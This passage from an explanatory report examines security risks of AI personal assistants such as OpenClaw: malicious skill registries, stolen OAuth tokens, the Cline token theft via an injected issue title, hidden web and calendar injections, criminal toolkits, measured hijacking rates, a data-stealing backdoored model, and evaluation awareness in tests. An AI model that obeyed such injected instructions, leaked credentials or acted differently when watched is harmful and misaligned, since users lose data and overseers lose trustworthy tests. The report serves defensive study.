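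The study found disclosure of sensitive information in 92.4% of cases, excessive power to act in 90.5%, and downloading and running outside code in 69.6%. These cannot be percentages of the 49 skills, because no whole number out of 49 gives 92.4%. They presumably describe a larger set of suspicious skills, so the safer conclusion is only that most of the attacks combined several methods.

The study proposes that each skill should declare the permissions it needs, see only the secrets required for its task, and ask before each action. It also recommends cryptographic checks that reveal whether someone has altered a skill. The limits on secrets would probably help most, because a weather skill that cannot read the mailbox password cannot steal it, even if its author intended it to.

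Koi Security counted 341 malicious skills out of 2,857 in the registry, or 12%, compared with the study's 2%. Its total was 301 higher than the study's and its malicious count was 292 higher, which would fit if the study had copied the registry just before most of the campaign's uploads. But the similarity of those differences may be a coincidence, and the two teams may also have used different standards.

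Papers disagree about the source and timing of later figures, which do not form a steady rise. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that Koi Security raised its count to 824 as the registry grew. *ASTELD* (2026) credits the same number to Bitdefender, out of more than 10,700 skills, or about 8%. *ASTELD* presents 1,184 as a later total, but *Towards Secure Agent Skills* dates that figure to 5 February, when the security team Antiy CERT attributed at least 1,184 skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677.

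*SkillGate* (2026) reports that the 1,184 skills made up roughly 20% of the registry, which implies a total of about 5,900. The registry was growing daily, and some counts may include skills that ClawHub had already deleted, so any percentage is meaningful only with its date and counting method.

The most careful count came later, in *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026). Researchers scanned a copy of the registry from 20 April, which contained 66,157 skills, and their program flagged 2,473 of them. They then studied how the flagged skills behaved when run, reviewed the evidence by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious, just under 1% of the registry. The true number may be higher, because they did not examine skills that the program had not flagged. By 15 July only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the registry, and 19 of those carried a "malicious" label.

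ClawHub had clearly improved its policing, but Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported new malicious skills in June, including two that carried password-stealing malware for Macs. Deleting a skill from the registry also does not help people whose passwords it has already stolen.

Automatic scanning for malicious skills is still unreliable. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites an analysis of 67,453 skills by three scanning tools. Of the skills flagged as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one tool and 0.69% by all three. This could mean that each tool misses most attacks, that each raises many false alarms, or both.

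False alarms are common. In a post on the OpenClaw blog, Steinberger reported that the team had closed over 700 ClawHub moderation cases in a month. Around 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the system had wrongly marked as suspicious. Loosening the filter would reduce these errors but let through more malicious skills.

### Why plain files help ordinary thieves

Criminals were using *infostealers* long before AI assistants existed. This malware searches a computer for saved passwords and other valuable data, then sends them to its operator. It can arrive in a pirated game or a fake update, and it doesn't need any features specific to language models.

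Such a theft yields more on a computer that runs OpenClaw. OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* found that the assistant, then called Moltbot, stored passwords and keys as readable text in one folder. Backup files there could still contain credentials the owner had deleted. A thief who copied the folder could open several connected accounts without exploiting any flaw in the assistant. Because the folder's location is predictable, an attacker only has to add one line to the malware's list of places to search.

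The memory files give a thief information that a password alone does not. Suppose an infostealer copies Dana's folder. The thief gets a key to the mailbox and notes that name Dana's bank, accountant and sister, and perhaps describe the tone Dana uses with each. With these, the thief could write a convincing request for money. If the malware can also change files, it can add false entries to the assistant's memory.

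Later versions fixed only part of this. Steinberger wrote that the project now gives the agent references to secrets, to keep the secrets themselves out of prompts, logs and transcripts. Version 2.0 moved conversations from separate files into a database and added a local store for credentials, but ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, notes that the store is not encrypted. Pogorelec adds that the browser keeps an unencrypted copy of part of a conversation to make the app start faster.

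Encryption would help if someone stole the computer while it was switched off. It would help less against malware on a running machine, because an assistant that works overnight has to unlock its credentials without its owner's help, and malware with the same rights might be able to unlock them too. Owners can limit the loss by giving the assistant separate accounts that hold little of value. Kaspersky recommends such accounts for messaging apps and a spare computer for OpenClaw.

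### Repairs

An audit in late January found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, eight of them critical. Vulnerability reports then arrived faster than the small volunteer project could read them. According to Steinberger, OpenClaw received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April. The team published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical.

Steinberger blames researchers who want credit for a frightening discovery, and some of the examples are unreasonable, such as a complaint that the agent can run commands, which it was built to do. But the project rejected these reports under its own trust model, which excludes most prompt injection, so the rejections do not show that the behaviour was harmless. There were also 535 published reports in less than four months, which is a large number.

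The team fixed faults in login checks, approvals and the sandbox. It also moved features out of the core program into optional plugins, which reduced the amount of outside code that every installation depends on. Attackers can tamper with such code. Early in 2026, one took over the publishing account for Axios, a widely used package, and released a malicious version that affected OpenClaw installations.

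In September, ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarised a review by the security company Trail of Bits, which confirmed 24 vulnerabilities. Two were of high severity and none were critical, and the project has fixed all those that needed action. Some involved permissions that did not carry through a multi-step task, or access that continued after the owner had revoked it. The two audits probably used different standards, so the drop from 512 to 24 exaggerates the progress, but it is encouraging that the review found no critical flaws.

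The default settings remain the weaker part. Version 2.0 adds a sandbox for untrusted code, but it is off by default. This version also lets several people work with one agent in shared sessions, though its makers warn that the controls on those sessions are not a security boundary. New users who accept the default settings are likely to know the least about either problem.

### Official warnings and employers' restrictions

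By mid-February 2026, China's industry ministry and the research company Gartner had both warned about OpenClaw, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Hires OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger*. The warnings left organisations and individuals to decide how to respond. The University of Toronto sent its staff a notice about CVE-2026-25253.

*220,000+ OpenClaw Instances Are Exposed. Here's How to Check Yours* (Bhardwaj) quotes Microsoft's security blog as advising businesses that, for most environments, the right decision may be not to deploy OpenClaw. Microsoft later announced Scout, an always-on agent for businesses built on OpenClaw's code with added security controls. The two positions are compatible if Microsoft was objecting to unmanaged installations, and they suggest that large companies wanted OpenClaw's abilities without its default settings.

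An employer that bans OpenClaw still has to check whether anyone has installed it. Chang and colleagues warn that employees may install such agents at work without telling anyone. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* adds that a badly configured copy on a company machine could become a back door that an attacker could command.

### The case for running an assistant locally

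The Foundation argues that people should own their assistant the way they own their laptop. Memory and settings stay on the owner's machine, the owner can switch to another model, and anyone can inspect the code. These features protect users, because no company can change the product overnight or lose every user's stored memories in one breach. Owners can also read the memory files directly, whereas Jarin and colleagues found that commercial assistants kept more than they showed.

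However, most owners get less privacy than the word "local" suggests. Unless the model also runs on their machine, its provider still receives the conversation and whatever files the agent reads. This is true even in OpenClaw's incognito mode, which only stops the usual transcript and automatic memory from being saved to disk. NVIDIA's NemoClaw offers more privacy by installing OpenClaw with open models and a more secure environment on the owner's hardware. But a local model can still follow a hidden instruction in an email and send files out through any channel the agent can use.

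Owners also take over work that a vendor would otherwise do. Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak vulnerability on its own servers, so its customers had nothing to install. When OpenClaw fixed CVE-2026-25253, every owner had to learn of the fix, update the software and replace any stolen token. A careful owner with a spare computer, separate accounts and a local model may well be safer with OpenClaw than with a commercial assistant, but someone who installs it on the family laptop, connects their main mailbox and forgets about it is probably less safe.

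## Attacks outside the laboratory: stolen access tokens and criminal prompt injection

Even a careful owner depends on every company that can access their accounts. Researchers carried out most of the known attacks on Claude, Copilot and Comet, using test data or their own accounts, and Cato knew of no victims of ReLeak. Criminals did publish malicious skills on ClawHub, but many of those delivered ordinary password-stealing malware. The best-documented theft involving an AI product also used a conventional method. In August 2025, an intruder used access tokens stolen from a chat agent to copy data from its customers' accounts.

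### The Drift breach

Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. The connection used OAuth, the standard behind the screens where users approve an app's access to their account. Once a company approves, the app receives an access token and often a *refresh token*, which it can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. Anyone who copies these tokens can query the company's records as if they were Drift.

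Salesloft kept Drift's tokens in its own Amazon cloud environment. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that a customer's Salesforce data was therefore only as safe as that environment, though most customers probably saw Drift as just another approved app.

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, to investigate. According to Salesloft's summary, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the intruder had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user, set up automated workflows and explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. They then entered Drift's Amazon environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account or the Amazon environment, or why the tokens were stored there.

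Google's report on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the copying of Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruder first counted each company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported records in bulk. One query requested the names, email addresses, phone numbers and job titles of users, and another up to 10,000 support cases. The intruder then searched the stolen data for Amazon keys, passwords and tokens for the data-storage service Snowflake. Google concluded that collecting such credentials was the main purpose. Support cases can contain them because people sometimes paste a password into a request for help.

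Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. The number that actually lost data may be lower.

Google's report lists the traces the intruder left but does not identify who first noticed the theft. Some requests came through the anonymity network Tor, and some came from software that identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". The intruder deleted the query jobs, but the logs remained, so customers could still check what had happened. On 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Revoking the tokens did not invalidate passwords the intruder had already copied, so each customer had to find and replace those.

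Salesloft initially indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. But on 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, disabled Drift's connection to Workspace and advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored with Drift as compromised.

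Salesloft later stressed, according to SecurityWeek, that the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift. This is true insofar as nobody had to fool the chat agent or find a bug in it. But customers had given Drift the tokens so that it could work in their accounts, and even a model immune to prompt injection would not have stopped the campaign.

### Context AI and Vercel

A breach in 2026 began with a product much closer to a personal assistant. In June 2025, Context AI released a consumer office suite with agents that built presentations and spreadsheets and could act in the user's other applications. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, was not a customer, but at least one of its employees signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026).

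Context AI found an intruder in its Amazon environment in March 2026. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike, informed one customer it had identified as affected and closed the environment. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken some consumers' access tokens. One of these tokens appears to have been used to access Vercel's Google Workspace.

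According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. There the attacker decrypted customers' *environment variables*, settings that a program reads when it runs and that often include passwords and keys, but only those that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel calls these variables "non-sensitive", an unfortunate term given that Vercel also told customers to treat any keys among them as exposed. Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later a small number of additional accounts, but gave no total. It closed the incident on 16 October.

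The two companies agree on the main events but emphasise different failures. Context AI notes that Vercel's settings apparently let one employee grant broad access to a company account. Vercel stresses that the attack originated at Context AI, whose compromised app may have exposed hundreds of users in many organisations. Vercel could have stopped the attack by requiring an administrator to approve such permissions. Context AI could have stopped it by having every token revoked in March, since closing its servers did not disable the copied tokens.

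### The stolen Cline token

Neither company reported any prompt injection. The clearest case in which injection seems to have led to a real theft involved Cline, an AI programming agent. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release an altered version of Cline's command-line program. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw on the user's computer. Cline replaced the release after about eight hours. The grith.ai blog post *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) put the number of downloads at about 4,000. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft had noted a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

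Cline had been using an agent based on Claude to sort the bug reports that strangers submit on GitHub. Willison (2026) explains how a prompt injection could expose the publishing token even though separate software published the releases. The agent and the release software shared a cache, a store of files kept for reuse. An instruction in the title of a bug report could make the agent plant files in the cache, and the nightly release job would then load them and expose its secrets. Anyone checking only the sorting agent's permissions could have missed this risk.

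*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that the researcher Adnan Khan had warned Cline about the weakness on 1 January. Someone else then found Khan's test attack before Khan had published it, and used it on Cline. Whoever held the token could have sent password-stealing software to the same 4,000 machines. It is unclear why they installed a legitimate assistant instead.

### Hidden instructions on live websites

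Cline's attacker had a specific target, but an attacker can also leave instructions on a public web page and wait for an assistant to read them. Three security teams have looked for such pages.

Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Software picked out typical injection phrases, Gemini classified the intent behind them, and people reviewed the results. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number were designed to steal data, but they were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the increase could be a few pages or a great many.

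*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a similar mixture. The most common aim was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past automated content checks (9.5%). Unit 42 had little information about which attacks worked, so it rated their severity by what the attacker intended. It therefore rates a hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database as "critical" even if no agent has ever obeyed it.

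The most clearly criminal example was a scam page selling "military glasses", which contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an automated ad reviewer to approve it. Shoppers stood to lose money whether or not they used an assistant. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had succeeded against a working ad-checking system.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten more pages found by the security company Forcepoint. One contained instructions for an agent with payment access to send $5,000 through PayPal. Another contained a request for a secret API key, but also an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden text players look for in hacking contests. A third contained a request for a poem about corn. Sewani takes the similar wording on different sites as a sign of organised tooling, but people copying well-known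 examples would produce the same pattern. The site with the PayPal instructions is also on Unit 42's list, so adding up the surveys' findings would count some pages twice.

These surveys could miss the most dangerous injections. A search for known phrases would miss an injection written like the EchoLeak email, which read as a normal business request. The surveys also don't cover private mailboxes, where an attacker can choose the victim. Phrase searches can flag harmless text too. Sewani points out that the phrases used to detect an attack also appear in articles explaining it, and Google's first searches turned up mostly harmless material of this kind.

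### Tools for sale

Criminals are preparing to use email to attack people through their AI assistants. *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026 by the email security company Proofpoint, describes tools advertised on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at around $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions, and are meant to target people whose assistants read this material for them.

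One version of the attack uses calendar invitations. Some calendars add an invitation before the recipient has accepted it, so an assistant asked about the day's meetings may read an agenda that the user has never opened. In Proofpoint's example, the agenda contained instructions to upload financial data and then delete the instruction. Another tool hid an instruction to hand over all the victim's spreadsheets inside a PDF of an ordinary confidentiality agreement. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal did not flag the file because it contained no malicious code. But the instruction was in a part of the file that an assistant might never process, and Proofpoint doubts that it would work.

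An advertisement on a criminal forum is weak evidence that a product works. Proofpoint itself calls the methods experimental and had not seen them used regularly or on a large scale. By October, though, hidden instructions had appeared in phishing emails. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found messages designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. If the person ignores such an email, the sender still has a chance to manipulate the assistant, with almost no extra effort.

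Neither Proofpoint nor the three web surveys documents a completed theft from a personal assistant.

### Why a theft could go unnoticed

That record is less reassuring because such thefts are hard to see. In the Copilot attacks, data left through Teams and Bing, and in the attack on Comet it left in a Reddit comment. A company's monitoring software would have recorded an employee's browser contacting a well-known service, as it does all day. The Drift thief used Tor and software with a conspicuous name, whereas a hijacked assistant uses the victim's own account, often from the usual device or the vendor's servers.

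Logs may not help much either. A typical record might show that Dana's assistant opened five emails and sent one, but not which of the five caused it to send that email. To find out, an investigator would need the full text that the model read, and the attacker may have told the assistant to delete the hostile message. Keeping that text would make investigations easier but would also create another store of private data that attackers could steal.

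Customers may also never learn that they have reason to check old logs, because vendors often fix these flaws quietly, as Microsoft did with Copilot.

Context AI missed part of its break-in even while investigating it, and an experiment by the researcher HD Moore suggests that other companies miss break-ins entirely. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt went to only one provider and contained a different fake secret, such as a key to an empty Amazon account. If anyone tried to use a secret, Moore knew which provider had leaked it. The experiment revealed that three providers had suffered breaches without knowing it. These leaks occurred at the providers and did not involve hijacked assistants, but the method could also work for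 assistants. A company could put a unique fake password in a mailbox and watch for attempts to use it.

The absence of public reports may mean little. If victims or vendors recognised and published one theft in a hundred, each independently, a hundred thefts would produce no public report about 37% of the time, and 300 would produce none about 5% of the time. Nobody knows the real fraction, but it is probably higher for a mass campaign, which would lead to emptied bank accounts, ransom demands and stolen files for sale. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread theft through prompt injection, but poor evidence against careful attacks on a few valuable targets.

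### Why criminals may prefer ordinary theft

Reports may also be scarce because there have been few thefts. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works well. The uncertain return is more likely to deter them than the cost of the tools, which is $150 a month. An injected email works only if the assistant retrieves it, the model follows its instructions and the vendor has not blocked the route for sending data out. With Drift's tokens, the thief could run the same reliable queries against one company after another.

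An experiment with an OpenClaw assistant called Fiu supports this view. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting strangers to email Fiu and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. Over 2,000 people sent more than 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. If the emails had been independent trials, this result would put the success rate per email below about 0.05% with 95% confidence.

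However, the attempts were far from independent. After about 500 emails, Fiu recorded in its memory that it was probably taking part in a security exercise, and obvious attacks made it more suspicious of other emails in the same batch until Irarrázaval began processing each one separately. Fiu also had explicit orders never to reveal that file because of an email and not to reply to emails at all. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist injection. Zhang and colleagues used a trained attacker and a less obvious goal against OpenClaw running on a different model, and most of their attempts to plant false memories succeeded. Fiu's record shows that amateurs can waste a lot of effort on a well-prepared assistant, but Dana can learn little from it about how an assistant that has to answer Dana's mail would fare against a skilled attacker.

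Google expects these attacks to become more worthwhile for criminals as assistants become more capable, and so more valuable to attack, and as criminals use their own agents to cut costs. The Cline theft suggests one way this could happen. The injection only had to work once to obtain a token, and after that the attacker no longer needed the agent. An assistant with access to a password or key that stays valid may therefore be worth attacking even if most attempts fail.

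## Experiments on how often assistants leak data

Researchers can measure how often such attempts fail by attacking assistants that hold only fake secrets. They usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves a stated goal. A user's chance of losing data also depends on how often attackers target that user and what the assistant can reach. The goal differs between studies. Zhang and colleagues counted planted memories when they reported a rate of 87.5% against OpenClaw, while other researchers count any hijacked action, whether or not data leaks.

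### How one model can have many success rates

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, attack success rates ranged from 0% to about 80%. VentureBeat took several of these rates from the model's *system card*, the developer's account of how it tested the model. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts failed. When Claude worked through a computer's graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's safeguards reduced this to 57.1%. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of a later system card, gives rates of 80.4% without safeguards and 7.4% with them for a separate browser test.

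These results are all for the same model, so the differences come from the task, the number of attempts and the protections around the model. Changing the model can matter as much. In the test where a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, the rate for Anthropic's later Mythos Preview was 0.43%.

The hijacking rate also depends on the attacker's skill. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a 2025 test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the AI Safety Institute. Existing attacks hijacked the agent 11% of the time, while new attacks that the testers developed succeeded 81% of the time. A low rate may therefore only mean that the testers used weak or familiar attacks.

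How often assistants leak data also depends on the type of data. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, attacked a fictitious banking agent. Even when an injection worked, most models withheld passwords but disclosed other personal data. They were more likely to disclose a password if the attacker also asked for one or two other personal details. Attacks worked best when the user's own task involved extracting data or authorising something, probably because the attacker's request then resembled that task. A test that targeted only passwords would have understated the risk of these agents leaking personal data.

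### Rewording a request that the model refused

In *The Framing Gap* (August 2026), Rahman and Kim examined how much an attack's wording matters. They gave a simple agent a fake secret, a rule that it could send the secret to only one trusted address, and a web page to summarise. The agent then chose a single action. Its tools only recorded the attempt, so nothing could leave the computer.

Each trial used a harmless page and a hostile one. Rahman and Kim counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret after reading the harmless page and leaked it after reading the hostile one. This excluded leaks that would have happened without an attack.

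The researchers first tested ten kinds of overt attack, running each 20 times per model. OpenAI's GPT-4o resisted all 200 attempts. The smaller GPT-4o mini leaked the secret in 10% of trials, and all of those leaks came from one kind of attack, which worked all 20 times.

Rahman and Kim then tested eight versions of that attack. Most of them disguised the leak as a routine technical step or made the attacker's address resemble the trusted one. GPT-4o now leaked the secret in 40% of trials. Two versions succeeded every time and three never did. One of the two that always worked on GPT-4o never worked on GPT-4o mini, so testing only that version would have made the smaller model look far safer. Rewording the attack greatly increased the leak rate in five of the six models.

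The agent's confidentiality rule made little difference. In a separate run, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 31.9% of trials with the rule and 38.1% without it. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model treated the hostile text as part of its task and carried it out, and that the attack did not work by overcoming the model's resistance to breaking the rule. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models identify the speaker largely by how the text sounds.

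A small gap between two published leak rates may be noise. The same set-up produced 51 leaks in 160 trials on one run and 64 on another, or 32% and 40%. Rahman and Kim call this a swing of about 13 percentage points, but the difference is 13 leaks, which is 8 percentage points.

Approaches that worked were also hard to find. Thirteen newly written ones failed in all 130 trials. However, an attacker who has a successful page can easily produce variations of it.

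These results are weak evidence about current assistants. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the four models from other developers were small. When Rahman and Kim tried similar pages on the ChatGPT product, all 48 valid attempts failed, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7.4%. They could not tell whether ChatGPT was using a different model, a filter or stricter instructions. They checked only whether the secret appeared in the reply, so they did not test for leaks through a connected mailbox.

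### Hijacked and careless agents

Rahman and Kim's agent took one step with imitation tools. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, ran the actual software of OpenClaw and two related assistants, NemoClaw and the security-focused SeClaw. They planted fake credentials that they could recognise later and tested each assistant with five models on 406 tasks. They then searched nine places where the credentials might turn up, including replies, outgoing messages and log files.

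In 100 of the tasks, the user asked the agent to work with a document that contained an injection. The injections had five aims, with 20 tasks for each:

- reverse a decision reported in the document
- send a message that the user wanted only as a draft
- act on a different file or other target
- take the wrong branch of an "if" instruction
- put credentials into an outgoing reply

Only the last of these steals credentials, so the overall rate mostly measures hijacking. On OpenClaw, the overall rate was 17% for Claude Opus 4.6, 58% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 61% for GPT-5.4, 65% for GPT-5.1-Codex and 67% for Gemini 3 Flash.

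Another 146 tasks tested whether credentials ended up in the wrong place. At least 70 of them contained no hostile text, and the danger came from an ordinary request. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to repair a mailbox connection, which requires it to read the password. Later in the same conversation, she asks for a guide for new allotment volunteers that explains how to reach the mailbox. The assistant copies the password into the guide, and Dana sends it to twenty people. An injection filter would not flag either request.

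On OpenClaw, the success rate over all 146 tasks ranged from 8.2% for Opus 4.6 to 67.8% for GPT-5.4. Niu and colleagues also scored each task from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that no credentials leaked, and gave more weight to the most sensitive credentials. Opus averaged 0.67. If it had leaked nothing in the other 91.8% of tasks, it would have averaged at least 0.92, so the 8.2% must leave out many partial leaks.

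However, the researchers counted some disclosures that many people would not call leaks. In 11 tasks, the user asked to see a project's settings and the agent displayed them with the passwords visible. This is careless, since the passwords remain in the chat history, but no outsider has received them.

The software around the model greatly affected attack success for some models but not others. Over all 406 tasks, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 69.7% of the time in OpenClaw and 21.9% in SeClaw. The rate for Opus 4.6 hardly changed, going from 21.9% to 20.9%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the injection rate rose from 58% in OpenClaw to 71% in SeClaw. Someone choosing an assistant would therefore need results for the exact combination of model and software.

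In 20 tasks, the attack did not depend on the model, because a malicious add-on ran its own code inside the assistant. These attacks succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, so even a model that resisted every other attack would have had an overall attack success rate of about 5% on those two systems. The researchers used a March 2026 version of OpenClaw, and later security changes may have reduced these rates.

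### A model with a hidden backdoor

An attacker who supplies the model itself does not need to inject any text while the victim is using it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, April 2026) describes an attacker who takes a freely available model, trains it further and publishes it as a specialist assistant for some profession. The extra training adds a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that starts only under certain conditions. Here it starts when the user's question contains particular words common in that field.

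When the backdoor activated, the model looked up what the assistant's memory held about the user and sent it to the attacker's server in a request that resembled an ordinary search. The user still received a helpful answer.

Zhang and Pei built such backdoors into three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and tested the models on questions about livestreaming, care for people with dementia, and AI coursework. For each combination of model, subject and trigger length, they asked 1,000 questions containing the trigger, and the model attempted the theft in 94.3% to 98.8% of them. The backdoor also activated by mistake on about 1% of ordinary questions when the trigger was a single word, and on 0.3% or less when it was longer. The models' scores on a general test of answer quality fell by less than 1%, so a user would be unlikely to notice the change.

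The 94% measures a different risk from the injection rates, most of which are lower. It applies only to people who have already installed the malicious model, and Zhang and Pei did not measure how many would do so. Customers of Claude or ChatGPT do not choose a model from a stranger. The danger is greater for OpenClaw owners who download one to keep their conversations off a company's servers, because that model could send their data out.

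Zhang and Pei also considered an attacker who uses the fake search service's replies to steer the conversation towards more personal details. They estimated that five exchanges could reveal about 7.8 of the 10 details in an invented user's profile. They modelled the conversation by multiplying success rates from separate experiments and assuming that the user kept cooperating, so the figure is best read as an upper limit.

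### Figures from AI companies and independent testers

The table gives recent rates from company tests and, for comparison, the injection results from Niu and colleagues. Large differences within a row are meaningful, but rates in different rows are not comparable because the attacks, tasks and definitions of success differ.

| Test | Success rates | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, computer use | Opus 4.6: 17.8%; Sonnet 4.6: 12.0%; Mythos Preview: 0.43% | One attempt, with extended thinking |
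| Anthropic, browser | Opus 4.6: 80.4%; Sonnet 4.6: 55.4%; Mythos Preview: 0.7% | Without safeguards |
| Anthropic, browser | Opus 4.6: 7.4%; Sonnet 4.6: 4.1%; Mythos Preview: 0% | With safeguards |
| Anthropic, programming | Opus 4.8: 2.09%; Fable 5: 0.41% | Attacks that adapt, 200 attempts per scenario |
| OpenAI, indirect injection | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77%; Terra: 3.32%; Luna: 2.94% | Average over several environments |
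| Niu and colleagues, OpenClaw | Opus 4.6: 17%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 58%; GPT-5.4: 61%; Gemini 3 Flash: 67% | 100 tasks, not all involving theft |

The 0% for Mythos Preview does not rule out a small risk. Its result without safeguards was one success in 148, and zero successes in a test of that size would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

Comparisons between different tests can easily mislead. In the programming figures that Digital Applied (2026) took from Anthropic's June system card, Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0% in its test and Opus 4.8 had a rate of 2.09% in its own. Claude may have become easier to hijack, or Anthropic may only have used stronger attacks on Opus 4.8.

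Whether a new model looks better or worse can also depend on which earlier model it is compared with. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises the company for reporting quietly that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Anthropic says the model's results for programming and computer use fall between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, did better than Opus 4.8 in the programming test. Mythos 5 can therefore be better than one earlier model and worse than another, so a headline that mentions only one comparison is incomplete.

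OpenAI's figures come from an August update to its GPT-5.6 system card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker. The relevant figure for someone like Dana is the 3.77% failure rate against indirect attacks, which is about 75 times as high.

Both companies have since released models that appear harder to hijack. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's September system card, notes better resistance to indirect injection. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Gemini rates in the table come from outside researchers' tests of preview versions, so they are a poor guide to Google's finished products.

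Independent tests that use the same attacks on every company's models offer a fairer comparison. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. It gives developers the successful attacks on their own models but holds some data back so they cannot train on the whole test. It also plans to add new scenarios and models every quarter. When Anthropic published Mythos 5's card in June, the model had the best result of any model so far on Gray Swan's injection test. CAISI has separately found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable than leading American ones.

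In Gray Swan's data, attacks that had beaten strong models were more likely to work on other models. Gray Swan published 95 attacks that had worked against an open model from the Qwen family but against none of the closed commercial models. A company that tested its assistant only with attacks that had beaten weak models could therefore report a very low attack success rate and learn almost nothing about the assistant's security.

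Even a well-designed test may misjudge a model that recognises it as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2's general behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, investigators found signs inside the model that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These were not injection tests, and cheema mainly objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, attacks will succeed more often in real use than in tests.

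### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

An attacker who fails once can usually send another email. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of earlier results, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At the 3.77% that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 18 tries would give an even chance.

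Real tries are not independent, however. The formula predicts that an attack with the 17.8% rate for Opus 4.6 would reach 79% after eight tries and near certainty long before 200, but in Anthropic's test it took 200 tries to reach 78.6%. The US government test showed a similar pattern. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that repeated attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, slightly less than the 82% the formula predicts for two tries.

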